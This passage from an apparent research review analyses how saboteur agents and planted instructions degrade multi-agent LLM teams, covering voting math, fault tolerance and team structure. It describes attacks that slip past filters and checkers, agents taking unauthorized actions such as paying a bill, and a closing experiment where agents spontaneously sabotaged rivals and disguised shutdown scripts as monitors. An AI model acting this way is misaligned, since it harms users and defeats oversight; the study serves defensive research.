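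Three saboteurs running GPT-6 Astra did less harm than a single one running GPT-4o, which spoiled 14.8 percent. Part of the improvement may come from the saboteurs, because Liu, Zhang and colleagues changed the model for every agent at once, and a newer model may be less willing to argue for something false, or worse at it. A ranking of tasks by their losses with GPT-4o-mini may not hold for current models, since a loss of two questions is too small to show much difference between tasks.

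The same study found a much larger contrast between answering a question and carrying out an action. With GPT-4o, when the three saboteurs aimed for a wrong final answer, they got one 28.3 percent of the time. When they aimed to make the system take an action the user had not authorized, such as creating a file, an unauthorized operation occurred in 96 percent of runs. Some of those operations would have happened anyway, since unauthorized operations also occurred in 49 percent of runs where the attack targeted only the answer. In one case, the coordinator saved its analysis in a file that nobody had asked for.

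Discussion among agents could make the damage worse. In a banking task, the user asked only for a change of address, but an instruction planted in a file told the agents to open an unrelated bill. An agent working alone opened the bill and changed the address without paying the bill. In a team of five, two agents at first recommended paying it. After one round of debate all five did, and the coordinator sent the money. The attack came through a document instead of a saboteur, but the recommendation to pay spread through the team much as a saboteur's bad suggestion would. A benchmark that checks only whether the address is correct would not count the payment as damage.

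Recent models also remain easy to mislead in some practical tasks. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested agents running models such as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash while an outside adviser gave them malicious advice. Performance fell by 40.6 percent on average, and agents that did well without the adviser were not reliably better at resisting it. The losses were 50.0 percent in web navigation, 46.1 percent in online commerce, and 25.8 percent, the smallest, in merging code. The adviser was not a member of a team, so the size of these losses may not carry over to teams, but they give reason to doubt that programming is always the easiest work to sabotage.

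## Why the form of a task changes the damage

The label "open-ended" covers four separate properties of a task, and a benchmark can have some of them without the others. A task may or may not have a single correct answer. The team may choose its answer from a list or write one itself. Answers also differ in how easily a colleague can check them, and some benchmarks give partial credit while others only mark answers right or wrong.

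| Benchmark | One correct answer? | Chosen or generated | Checking an answer | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Yes | Chosen | Cheap for an agent that knows the subject | All or nothing |
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | Chosen | Often slow, because the questions are hard | All or nothing |
| GSM8K | Yes | Generated | Cheap: rework a few steps | All or nothing |
| Arithmetic | Yes | Generated | Cheap: repeat the calculation | All or nothing |
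| Arithmetic with hidden traps | Yes | Generated | Uncertain: a second attempt may fall into the same trap | All or nothing |
| HumanEval | No | Generated | Cheap with tests, slow by reading | All or nothing |
| Biographies | No | Generated | Slow: look up each claim | Not stated, probably partial |
| Translation | No | Generated | Slow: needs a careful reader of both languages | Partial |
| Comparing two replies | Yes, the human verdict | Chosen | Slow: a matter of judgment | All or nothing |

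The entries on checking are rough, because the effort required depends on the team's tools as well as the task. Xie and colleagues group HumanEval and Biographies together, but the two match on only the first two properties. The task of comparing replies, which Huang and colleagues call subjective, has nearly the same entries as MMLU-Pro.

### What a vote can absorb

A team can put a short answer to a vote, and the arithmetic of voting shows how much protection that gives. Suppose five honest agents answer a question with two options. Each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

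10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94.2 percent.

Now a saboteur that always votes for the wrong option replaces one of the five. Three of the four honest agents have to be right, and the probability falls to

4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ = 81.9 percent.

The team has lost nearly all the benefit of having five members but still does slightly better than one honest agent working alone. If the saboteur also argues its case and cuts the accuracy of the other four to 72 percent, the same formula gives a team accuracy of 68.7 percent, which is lower than that of any honest member. Voting limits the damage from one bad vote but offers little protection once the saboteur has influenced how the others vote.

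The last figure assumes that the saboteur sways each agent separately. If it instead wins over all four on one question in ten and has no effect on the rest, each honest agent is again right 72 percent of the time, but the team is right 73.7 percent of the time.

A longer list of options helps the honest agents, provided their mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. Suppose there are ten options, wrong votes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, and the team breaks ties at random. Five honest agents would be right about 98.6 percent of the time, and four honest agents with a saboteur about 95 percent. The saboteur's vote then lowers accuracy by less than four percentage points instead of twelve.

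But *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that today's models share much of their training data and design, so their errors are strongly correlated, and the majority can outvote the one agent that has the right answer. By a standard formula, n correlated voters are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones.

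Correlated errors also change what a saboteur can achieve. If the four honest agents always made the same mistakes, the saboteur's single vote could never change the result, and the team would be right 80 percent of the time with or without it. In a team that shares one model, as in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, a saboteur probably does most of its damage by persuading other agents to change their answers.

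Discussion makes the votes even less independent. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents debated for up to twelve rounds, and the effective number of independent votes fell as the rounds went on. After three rounds, debate had improved the majority's accuracy only modestly, and the agents were unanimously wrong more often than agents that had reconsidered their answers alone. In Xie and colleagues' decentralized teams, agents speak in turn and each reads the discussion so far before answering, so from the start only the first speaker gives an independent opinion.

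A team may not need discussion to improve its answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) reports that simple majority voting produces most of the improvement usually credited to debate. Across seven benchmarks, voting without discussion raised the average accuracy of a small Qwen model from 72.0 to 76.9 percent. On questions like these, a team that voted before talking would keep most of the gain, and a saboteur would have no chance to persuade the other agents before they voted.

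A saboteur can still exploit the voting rules. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw in their own voting procedure. Eight honest agents judged whether the evidence supported a claim, and split five to three in favor of "insufficient." Two saboteurs voted "support," which tied the vote. The published tie-break rule favored "support," so the honest minority's view became the official result without the saboteurs persuading anybody. The researchers fixed the flaw by requiring the winning answer to lead by at least one vote.

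### Why a draft carries its errors forward

Counting votes requires identical answers. Three agents that solve a word problem can all write 42, but three biographies of the same scientist will differ, and three working programs may have no line in common. Teams that write biographies or programs therefore tend to keep one draft and revise it.

The form of a task changes what honest agents have to do to counter sabotage. An agent that picks the right option in a multiple-choice question cancels the saboteur's vote, even without noticing that the vote was wrong. But an agent editing a scientist's biography has to find the false sentence. If it doesn't, the sentence stays in the final text, even if the agent knows everything else about the scientist and improves every other paragraph.

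A misleading comment can make an error harder to find. Huang and colleagues describe faulty code accompanied by a comment saying that somebody had already corrected the bug. The team noticed the fault when the comment was absent, but all six systems they studied could accept the code when it was included. Syntactic errors, which break the rules of the programming language, did less harm than semantic ones, where the program runs but does the wrong thing. Syntactic errors hardly affected a system called Self-collaboration, which runs its code through an outside compiler, though a compiler can't tell that a loop should have started at 1 instead of 0.

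More errors in one message did not always do more damage. When Huang and colleagues raised the share of altered lines in a message from 40 to 60 percent, three of the six systems did better, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. A saboteur working on a shared draft therefore has reason to plant only a few errors.

Xie and colleagues found that with one saboteur using reframing, accuracy on HumanEval fell from 56 percent in teams of three to 31 percent in teams of six. If honest agents could outvote the saboteur, adding more of them should raise accuracy. By the arithmetic above, a team with one saboteur scores 64 percent on a two-option question when it has three members and 81.9 percent when it has five. Xie and colleagues give no matching figures for honest teams, so some of the fall may come from large teams being worse at programming, but the result is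 still hard to reconcile with outvoting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a saboteur plants five false claims in a biography. Other agents check the draft, and each catches any given false claim 80 percent of the time, independently of the rest.

| Checkers | Chance that a given false claim survives | Chance that at least one of five survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 67% |
| 2 | 4% | 18% |
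| 4 | 0.16% | 0.8% |

Four careful checkers can all miss the same false claim if they run on the same model. Suppose that model lacks the knowledge to catch one false claim in ten. Each checker still catches 80 percent overall, because it catches more than 80 percent of the rest. The chance that at least one false claim gets past all four is now 41 percent, and adding more checkers that run on the same model barely reduces it.

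Even this is optimistic, because the saboteur chooses what to plant, whereas in a vote the user sets the question. If the saboteur runs on the same model as the checkers, it may be able to guess which subjects the model handles poorly and could take all five claims from those.

A team could avoid merging drafts by having its members write complete answers separately and then choosing one. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, built such a system. Worker agents answer alone, and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, such as whether it invents facts. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A few evaluators that give absurd scores can't move this point far, so the method works as long as most evaluators are honest.

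In principle, this restores much of the protection of voting, since a false claim in one draft can't spread to the others. The tests don't show how well it would work for prose. Jo and Park used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and the sabotaged answers contained advertisements and randomly changed numbers, which are much easier to spot than a plausible false date. Evaluators that have the same blind spot would all give the false date full marks.

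### How the scoring rule changes the result

The same amount of damage can produce very different scores. Suppose a saboteur randomly spoils 2 percent of the lines in a team's work. A 20-line program that needs every line to be correct will work only about 67 percent of the time, since 0.98²⁰ is about 0.67. A 20-sentence text scored by the share of correct sentences will get 98 percent on average.

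In the biography illustration with the shared blind spot, an average of 0.5 false claims survive per biography. If each biography makes 50 claims, scoring with partial credit would lower the average score by only one percentage point. But a reader who wanted biographies with no false claims would have to reject 41 percent of them.

So an error may do real harm even if the score drops only slightly. If a team translating a medicine label writes "twice a day" instead of "once a day," a similarity score like the one Huang and colleagues used for translation would fall very little.

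All-or-nothing scoring can mislead in the other direction, by overstating the damage. HumanEval gives no credit to a program that fails on one unusual input, even if a programmer might fix it in a minute. Fake injection lowered decentralized teams' scores by 29 points on HumanEval and 25 on biographies. If biographies earn partial credit, the 25-point loss may be worse, because it would mean that a large part of the text was wrong.

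Researchers could avoid this by scoring each task both ways. For programming, they would report the share of tests a program passes and whether it passes them all. For biographies, they would report the share of claims that are false and the share of biographies with any false claim. The comparison between writing and programming would then no longer depend on different scoring methods.

### Testing the explanations on word problems

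GSM8K is a useful test of all these explanations. Each of its word problems has one correct answer, yet fake injection lowered decentralized teams' scores by 29 points, as much as on HumanEval.

Having one correct answer that was easy to check did not protect these teams. Honest teams solved nearly every problem, so the other agents could presumably have worked out the right number themselves. They may not have tried, since each agent read its colleagues' solutions before writing its own. They may also have checked the arithmetic but not the assumptions behind it. If a saboteur asserts that problems of this type always count a month as four weeks, an agent can verify every multiplication that follows and still get the wrong total.

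All-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation for the result. It fits, since one false premise ruins the whole answer, but MMLU is scored the same way, and the same attack lowered the score there by only 9 points.

The loss of an honest vote accounts for only part of the damage. A saboteur using suboptimal fixation also replaces an honest voter, and it argues for a wrong answer as well. This lowered decentralized teams' scores on GSM8K by 11 points. If that is roughly the effect of a bad vote plus some persuasion, at least 18 of the 29 points came from the false facts. With 100 questions in each condition, an 18-point gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

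The best-supported explanation for the larger losses is that the teams had to generate their answers. Averaged over the three team structures, fake injection lowered scores relative to the honest team's by 21 percent on GSM8K, 21 percent on Arithmetic, 22 percent on HumanEval and 24 percent on Biographies. On the multiple-choice tasks, it lowered them by 9 percent on MMLU and 12 percent on MMLU-Pro. The losses on the four generated tasks were almost the same, even though those tasks differ in whether they have one correct answer, how easy they are to check and how they are scored. Those four figures are so close partly by luck, since each could easily be off by five percentage points, but the gap between them and the multiple-choice figures is larger than that.

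A list of options may protect a team by exposing false premises. If a saboteur's invented rule leads to 36 and the options are 30, 42, 48 and 60, the honest agents have a reason to recheck the problem. Without a list, 36 looks as plausible as any other number. The same list could help a saboteur that uses suboptimal fixation, because it supplies wrong answers to promote, and that method did do more damage on multiple-choice questions. Researchers could test the effect of options directly by giving teams the same word problems with and without them. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues did so, and their multiple-choice questions differ from their other tasks in subject and difficulty as well as form.

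The form of the task doesn't fully explain the damage, which also depends a good deal on how the team is organized. On GSM8K, the same attack lowered scores by 29 points in decentralized teams, 21 in layered teams and 9 in centralized teams.

### Agreement despite unreliable members

Computer scientists studied unreliable team members long before language models. Byzantine fault tolerance is a group's ability to reach agreement even when some members behave arbitrarily, whether they break down, make mistakes or lie. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

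Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, give the classical result. If N agents can all exchange messages directly, and B of them are Byzantine, a procedure that guarantees agreement exists only if

N ≥ 3B + 1.

A team therefore needs at least four members to withstand one saboteur, and seven to withstand two. To see why three is too few, suppose Ann receives the number 17 from Bob, while Carol reports that Bob told her 13. Either Bob gave them different numbers or Carol is lying, and Ann can't tell which. A fourth member who also heard from Bob would give her another report to compare.

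The guarantee depends on messages arriving on time, each agent knowing who sent them, and honest members following a fixed procedure exactly. Even then, it covers only agreement, and the agreed answer is guaranteed to be true only if the honest members begin with the truth and the procedure preserves it.

In many teams of language-model agents, everyone reads the same conversation, so a saboteur cannot tell Ann one thing and Carol another. That removes the difficulty in the three-member example. The problem is the assumption about honest members, because a language model's answer depends on what it has just read. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts this with Paxos, a classical procedure in which a value becomes permanent once a majority has accepted it. If three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, then 17 has a majority, but any of them may change its answer after reading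 the others' reasoning. A saboteur can exploit this without breaking any rule of the procedure.

### What happened when language models took part

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of agents about as easy a task as possible. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of the starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number over another. Even with no saboteur, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of two Qwen models succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and the smaller in 15.8 percent, and groups of 4 did better than groups of 16.

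Warning the agents in their instructions that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4 percent to 59.1 percent, even though no malicious agents were present.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four saboteurs to eight honest agents. The honest agents succeeded less often, but they rarely settled on an improper result. Most failed runs ran out of time. On this task, the saboteurs' main effect resembled execution delay more than a corrupted answer.

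Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, using a small Llama model. In theory, a suitable procedure could cope with up to seven saboteurs. In one set of trials, with ten per condition, the agents agreed seven times with no saboteurs, once with two and three times with four. This result doesn't contradict the classical theorem, which is about whether a good procedure exists and doesn't cover agents that improvise.

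Before each round, a classical filter removed as many of the highest and lowest proposals as there were saboteurs, and the honest agents saw only the rest. They then agreed in all ten trials, with two saboteurs and with four. The filter also worked when the researchers overestimated the number of saboteurs.

But the saboteurs had instructions to push toward the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that a saboteur proposing values within the honest range could get past it. Suboptimal fixation works this way. It is also unclear which of several biographies would count as the highest and lowest.

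Some classical methods also assume that an honest agent moves to a position between the opinions it has heard. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested this on eight models with up to 9 billion parameters by measuring how strongly each believed a statement before and after hearing from a peer. The models often ended up outside the range between their own opinion and the peer's, and sometimes moved away from the peer's. In simulations of 10,000 agents that followed the measured pattern, populations of four of the eight models became confident of false statements without a saboteur, so agreement alone is weak evidence that a team is right.

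Prose raises a further problem because classical procedures treat answers as matching only if they are identical, character for character. Xu, Ounis and colleagues tried comparing meanings instead, using software that turns each agent's explanation into a direction in space. The angle between two directions measures how much the explanations differ. Honest explanations typically lay 0.53 radians from the center of the group, and a tenth of them lay beyond 0.99. Explanations that reached the same verdict from corrupted reasoning typically lay between 0.58 and 0.85 radians away. A limit tight enough to exclude the corrupted explanations would have excluded many honest ones.

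Requiring a stricter template made corrupted explanations easy to separate from honest ones. The spread among honest explanations shrank to about a twentieth of its earlier size, while the corrupted ones stayed as far out as before. A designer can therefore make an open-ended task easier to protect by narrowing the form of the answer, though a user who asks for a biography may not want one written to a strict template.

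### Claims to have beaten the bound

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that language models do better than the classical limit allows. They built networks of seven agents, six of them malicious, and found that the majority was still right on 70 to 90 percent of GSM8K questions. They attribute this to the models' skepticism toward wrong messages.

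A simpler reason may be that the malicious agents were often right. Before any discussion, between 63 and 71 percent of the agents' answers were correct, so even if the one honest agent was always right, the six malicious ones must have been right more than half the time. The experiment paired a stronger model with a weaker one that stood in for the saboteurs, and a weak model that often finds the right answer is a poor substitute for a saboteur. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, which they picked because strong and weak models differed on them.

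In a later test by Zheng and colleagues, six of seven agents started with wrong answers, and in a fully connected network all seven ended with the right one. Their method uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is correct, and gives more weight to answers that score well. They trained the estimator on answers they had already marked right or wrong. The classical bound applies to agents that can rely only on what the others tell them, whereas these agents had a way to check the answers.

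A version of the method that uses less compute asks each agent how confident it is, but a saboteur can lie. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) teamed four honest agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol with three saboteurs on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Working alone, the honest agents solved every problem. When the team relied on stated confidence and the saboteurs claimed to be certain, the honest agents' accuracy fell to 10 percent. Their accuracy was 93 percent when each agent instead scored its colleagues' answers itself and ignored the worst.

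Three saboteurs out of seven exceeds the classical bound, so easy checking can make up for a shortage of honest members. GSM8K teams could lose so much on problems they were able to check because nothing in their procedure made them score a colleague's answer before relying on it. Lee and colleagues tested only questions with one verifiable answer, and they warn that an overconfident agent may give low scores to correct colleagues and stay wrong. In a biography task, the agents would be scoring claims they may be unable to verify.

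## How team structure spreads or contains sabotage

To stop a false claim, an honest agent has to read it, recognize that it is false, and have enough authority to keep it out of the answer. The team's structure determines who reads each message and who decides the final answer.

### Following one false claim

Suppose a user wants a program that rounds prices to whole numbers, with halves rounded up. The saboteur claims that Python's built-in rounding function does this, but it rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2. In a team of three, the claim could spread differently depending on which of Xie and colleagues' coding procedures the team follows.

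In a decentralized team, both honest agents read the saboteur's claim and either can object, but neither is assigned to check it. If the saboteur speaks first, its colleagues read the claim before they have written any code. If it speaks last in the round, both have already written a program, and it has to persuade them to abandon their own work. The saboteur has two of the three votes once it convinces one of them.

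If the saboteur in a centralized team is the expert, the coordinator reads the expert's claim and can ignore it when writing the program. If the coordinator accepts the claim, the evaluator may still notice what happens to 2.5, but the coordinator decides whether to act on that feedback.

In a layered team whose analyst is a saboteur, the solver can reject the suggested function and the validator can correct the code. Neither can question the analyst or send the work back, because each agent speaks only once.

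The saboteur's role matters as much as the structure:

| Team | Saboteur's role | Who can still keep the claim out |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Any peer | The two honest agents, if both vote against it |
| Centralized | Expert | The coordinator, with the evaluator's advice |
| Centralized | Evaluator | The coordinator |
| Centralized | Coordinator | Nobody, although the other two can object |
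| Layered | Analyst | The solver or the validator |
| Layered | Solver | The validator |
| Layered | Validator | Nobody |

Xie and colleagues assigned the saboteur's role at random. If each role was equally likely, the saboteur gave the team's final answer in a third of the centralized and layered runs. Honest layered teams solved 76 percent of HumanEval problems, so their score would have fallen by about 25 points if the saboteur had ruined every program it submitted as the final answer. Under fake injection, it fell by only 10 points. Many saboteurs in the final role, the validator's, must therefore have submitted working programs, perhaps because they were told to spread false information rather than write bad code. An attacker who deliberately took the final role could probably do more damage than one placed at random.

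### Where structure made a difference

Fake injection lowered HumanEval accuracy by 29 points in decentralized teams, 11 in centralized teams and 10 in layered ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that misinformation spreads easily among peers because no central agent validates it. Averaged over all six benchmarks in their results, the disadvantage of decentralized teams is mostly limited to fake injection.

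| Method | Decentralized | Centralized | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal fixation | 8.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Fake injection | 18.8 | 9.3 | 12.2 |
| Reframing | 11.7 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| Average of the three | 13.1 | 8.5 | 10.7 |

*Accuracy drop in percentage points.*

Suboptimal fixation did the same damage in every team structure, so a one-sided argument seems to work about as well on a coordinator or a validator as on voting peers. The difference between two structures in any of the first three rows has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Only the gap between decentralized and centralized teams under fake injection is clearly too large to be chance.

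Sabotage lowered the scores of centralized teams the least, but those teams also scored lower without it, averaging 70.7 percent compared with 75.8 percent for each of the other structures. With a saboteur, centralized teams averaged 62.2 percent, decentralized teams 62.8 percent and layered teams 65.1 percent. On these averages, a user who expected sabotage would gain nothing by choosing a centralized team over a decentralized one.

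### Matching the labels

Huang and colleagues report average drops of 5.5 points for hierarchical teams, 10.5 for flat teams and 23.7 for linear ones. "Hierarchical" corresponds only loosely to "layered," so it is unclear whether both studies suggest that layers protect a team.

| Xie and colleagues | Closest match in Huang and colleagues | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Flat | In the flat systems, one agent issues the result without a vote |
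| Centralized | Hierarchical, in part | The upper agent in a hierarchical team can compare several agents' answers, while the coordinator writes the only one |
| Layered | Linear | Almost none in the coding test |

The definition of a hierarchical team is unclear. Huang and colleagues formally define it as a strict top-down tree, but their diagram includes two agents that talk to each other, which such a tree does not allow.

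The layered and linear teams are similar enough to compare their results directly. One of Huang's two linear systems, Self-collaboration, has an analyzer, a coder and a tester, much like the analyst, solver and validator in Xie and colleagues' layered team. Both teams solved about 76 percent of HumanEval problems when every agent was honest. With a faulty coder, Self-collaboration fell to 43 percent when the researchers rewrote the coder's role and 41 percent when they altered its messages. The layered team, with its randomly placed saboteur, fell only to between 62 and 72 percent under the three methods meant to spoil the answer.

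Nearly the same structure therefore looks fragile in one study and fairly robust in the other. The two studies used different models and attacks. When comparing structures, Huang and colleagues also sabotaged only agents that did the main work, which in Self-collaboration meant the only agent writing code. In one of their hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was one of two debaters, so an honest judge also heard from an honest debater. They attribute the resilience of hierarchical teams to this kind of duplication, which lets an upper agent compare several attempts at the same task, though a team could have many levels without it.

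The ranking of team structures has other weaknesses. Only two systems represent each structure, and those systems also differ in size, instructions and tools. The linear and flat groups each include a system that did only coding, the task most vulnerable to sabotage, while the hierarchical group does not. The paper's conclusion also gives the hierarchical drops as 12.1 and 9.2 points for the two attacks, which is inconsistent with an average of 5.5. The 5.5 figure is probably correct, because the averages by structure and the averages by attack and model both give an overall drop of 13.3 points.

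### What happens to a single message

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of team structure from the saboteur's skill. Teams of five agents made yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers replaced chosen agents' messages with a fixed answer based on the person's gender, then counted how many later decisions changed. The figures below are for the small model Qwen3-8B.

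In a chain, where each agent reads only the message before its own, replacing the first agent's message changed about 25 percent of the second agent's decisions. In a star, where one central agent exchanges messages with four outer ones, replacing the center's first message changed about 27 percent of the outer agents' decisions and 22 percent of the center's own final decisions. Replacing the messages of up to three outer agents changed almost nothing. In fully connected teams, where all agents read each other's messages, decisions also changed little until the researchers replaced four of the five messages.

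Open discussion looks safe in these results, but decentralized teams lost the most to fake injection. One reason for the contrast is that the agents in the experiment went back to answering honestly after the replaced message, so no saboteur took part in the final vote. Another is that yes-or-no decisions suit a vote better than programs do. A changed decision did not always follow the planted answer, and in chains one of the Gemma models tended to move away from it.

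*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured how often teams carried out harmful tasks, and no structure was safest on every benchmark. On one benchmark, star teams carried out the harmful task in 31 percent of cases, chain teams in 16 percent, and mesh teams, whose members communicate directly, in 7 percent. On another, the rates were 17.5 percent for stars, 42.5 percent for chains and 20.6 percent for mesh teams. Harmful actions are a different outcome from wrong answers, but the ranking changed so much between benchmarks that the results give little support to a general rule about structure.

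### Do layers protect?

Under reframing, layered teams' accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94 to 69 percent, about four times the loss in either of the other structures. This is the clearest evidence against layers, and it contradicts Xie and colleagues' own summary.

The validator may have checked the calculation without noticing that an earlier agent had changed the problem, or the saboteur may have been the validator. A saboteur that spoiled every answer from that position would lower the score by about 31 points, more than enough to explain the loss. Xie and colleagues do not break down the results by the saboteur's role, so either explanation could be right.

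More checking does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a team of ten agents in five layers, including a reviewer, a critic and a final validator. Without an attack, the team completed 80 percent of its tasks correctly. In one attack, the team retrieved a web page containing false instructions and invented citations. This material typically passed through four to six handoffs, and the team recovered the correct result less than 10 percent of the time. This held for all three models tested: GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

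The highest recovery rate for any of the four attacks was 22 percent. Some of the attacks forged the reviewer's and critic's verdicts, so they are poor tests of honest checking. The web-page attack is a fairer test because it left the checkers honest, although the recovery rate covers only attacks that had already entered the team.

Later agents can still help, however. In the chains that Chataigner and colleagues studied, the effect of a replaced message generally weakened as more agents handled the decision, and it tended to be largest when the message came just before the final decision. A later agent probably helps most when it can compare the work with something outside the chain, such as the user's original request or the result of running the program.

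### The coordinator as a single point of failure

A centralized team depends on its coordinator. Xie and colleagues warn that the team may become highly vulnerable if the saboteur takes that role, but they do not separately report runs with a saboteur as coordinator. The average 11-point loss on HumanEval under fake injection could come from a 33-point loss when the saboteur was the coordinator and no loss otherwise.

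Liu and colleagues tested a corrupted coordinator in their MADBench debates. It spoiled every answer that the team had got right without an attack, while one saboteur among the five debaters spoiled 14.8 percent. The 100 percent rate is partly a result of the test's design, because the coordinator was told to ignore the debaters and return a chosen wrong answer. It could do this by its authority alone, without persuading anyone. The attack is also not very covert, since anyone comparing the final answer with the debaters' advice could see the mismatch. In a separate attack, the coordinator assigned irrelevant calculations, and the median team used 81 percent more tokens.

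An honest coordinator can also choose the saboteurs' answer even when the honest debaters haven't adopted it. When three of the five debaters colluded, the team lost 28.3 percent of its correct answers, yet at most 3.3 percent of honest debaters who began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. In one debate, both honest debaters initially gave the correct answer, the film *Avatar*. After reading the saboteurs' case for *Endgame*, neither adopted that answer, but they retreated to "inconclusive" and "ambiguous," and the coordinator chose *Endgame*.

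A coordinator that weighs evidence can also choose the correct answer when most agents are wrong. In another debate, three of the five agents relied on forged documents and answered Clarke, while the other two correctly answered Clauser. The coordinator compared the evidence and chose Clauser, whereas a majority vote would have chosen Clarke.

Huang and colleagues tested whether a faulty agent does more damage when it gives instructions than when it carries them out. In a two-agent coding system, accuracy was 25.3 percent with a faulty instructor and 29.3 percent with a faulty programmer. In a five-agent system, it was 22.0 percent with a faulty product manager and 26.8 percent with a faulty programmer. Accuracy was lower in both systems when the faulty agent gave the instructions, but gaps of four or five points on 164 problems are only about one standard error.

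Having a coordinator did little to contain a bad specialist in *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which put one disruptive agent in teams of four specialists and tested ten models. Averaged over the models, the attack succeeded 43.6 percent of the time with a coordinator, and 47.4 percent of the time both when agents spoke in a fixed order and when they chose whom to hand the work to. The disruptive agent could produce obvious nonsense, so it was easier to spot than a covert saboteur.

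### Larger teams and longer discussions

Under reframing, the HumanEval accuracy of Xie and colleagues' decentralized teams fell from 56 to 31 percent as the teams grew from three agents to six, even though adding honest agents should dilute a saboteur's influence. Accuracy also fell when three agents discussed a problem for up to four rounds instead of one.

In the experiments by Amayuelas and colleagues, by contrast, sabotaged teams became more accurate as they grew. Some of that gain was automatic, because a team of two had only one honest agent alongside the saboteur and scored close to zero. The accuracy they lost between the first round and the last was about the same at every size, so the researchers conclude that team size has a limited effect. More rounds of debate did not help these teams recover, and made little difference in the MADBench debates either.

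The disagreement is hard to settle because Xie and colleagues don't report how honest teams scored at each size or length. In their main experiment, honest decentralized teams solved 84 percent of HumanEval problems. If honest teams of three and six both scored 84, the saboteur's damage grew from 28 points to 53. If honest teams of three scored 84 but honest teams of six scored 59, the damage was 28 points at both sizes, and the whole decline came from larger teams being worse at programming.

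Studies of honest teams suggest that size alone usually changes accuracy by only a few points:

- **Mathematics.** As teams grew from two agents to six, accuracy rose from 53.4 to 56.6 percent on one benchmark and from 66.6 to 70.2 percent on another, according to *M3MAD-Bench* (2026).
- **Legal reasoning.** Larger teams did slightly better in *L-MAD* (2026).
- **Product descriptions.** In *MADIAVE* (2025), where agents inferred unstated features of products, teams of three to five scored between 85.2 and 86.8 percent. Two agents that debated for longer scored 87.9 percent with the same total number of model calls.

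None of these changes comes close to 25 points, so the saboteur probably caused much of the decline that Xie and colleagues observed. But none of the three studies tested programming, where merging six agents' ideas into one working program may be much harder than voting on an answer.

The missing comparison matters more when judging the effect of discussion length, because honest teams can also get worse as they talk. In *L-MAD*, accuracy gradually declined as discussions grew to five rounds, but in a pilot test of 50 science questions in *When Order Matters* (2026), answers improved, mostly by the fourth round. A decline over four rounds could therefore come from the saboteur or from discussion itself.

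Xie and colleagues' test of team size also changed the length of the discussion. Their agents speak in turn, so two rounds contain six messages in a team of three and twelve in a team of six. The last speaker in the larger team has to keep track of the original problem after reading eleven messages, even though the saboteur wrote only two of the twelve. Testing six agents for a single round would keep the total at six messages and help show whether the damage comes from team size or conversation length.

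## Whether models sabotage on their own, and how well they hide it

In nearly all the team experiments described so far, the researchers created the saboteur, and even the lying scout in Anthropic's trust experiment followed a script. The results can't show how often an agent would sabotage its team without instructions, because the researchers chose how many saboteurs to include.

Suppose a saboteur lowers its team's accuracy by 20 percentage points. The average loss across all teams is 20 points if an attacker plants a saboteur in every team, but 0.02 points if one team in 1,000 contains an agent that sabotages on its own. A company worried about attackers can use the damage figures directly, while one worried about its own models also needs to know how often they sabotage without being told to.

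### Three agents with conflicting orders

In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic observed sabotage it had not asked for. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different programming language. The program ran on a machine that all three could change, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

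With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down competing programs. Some also disguised their programs or scripts. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it running. Another, running Opus 4.8, presented its shutdown script as a system health monitor. Anthropic gives examples of disguise but doesn't count how often agents used it.

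The conflicts ended in a truce in 98 percent of runs with Claude Mythos 5. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. Agents sometimes behaved badly before reaching a truce. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out first, and the agents later reversed the lockout.

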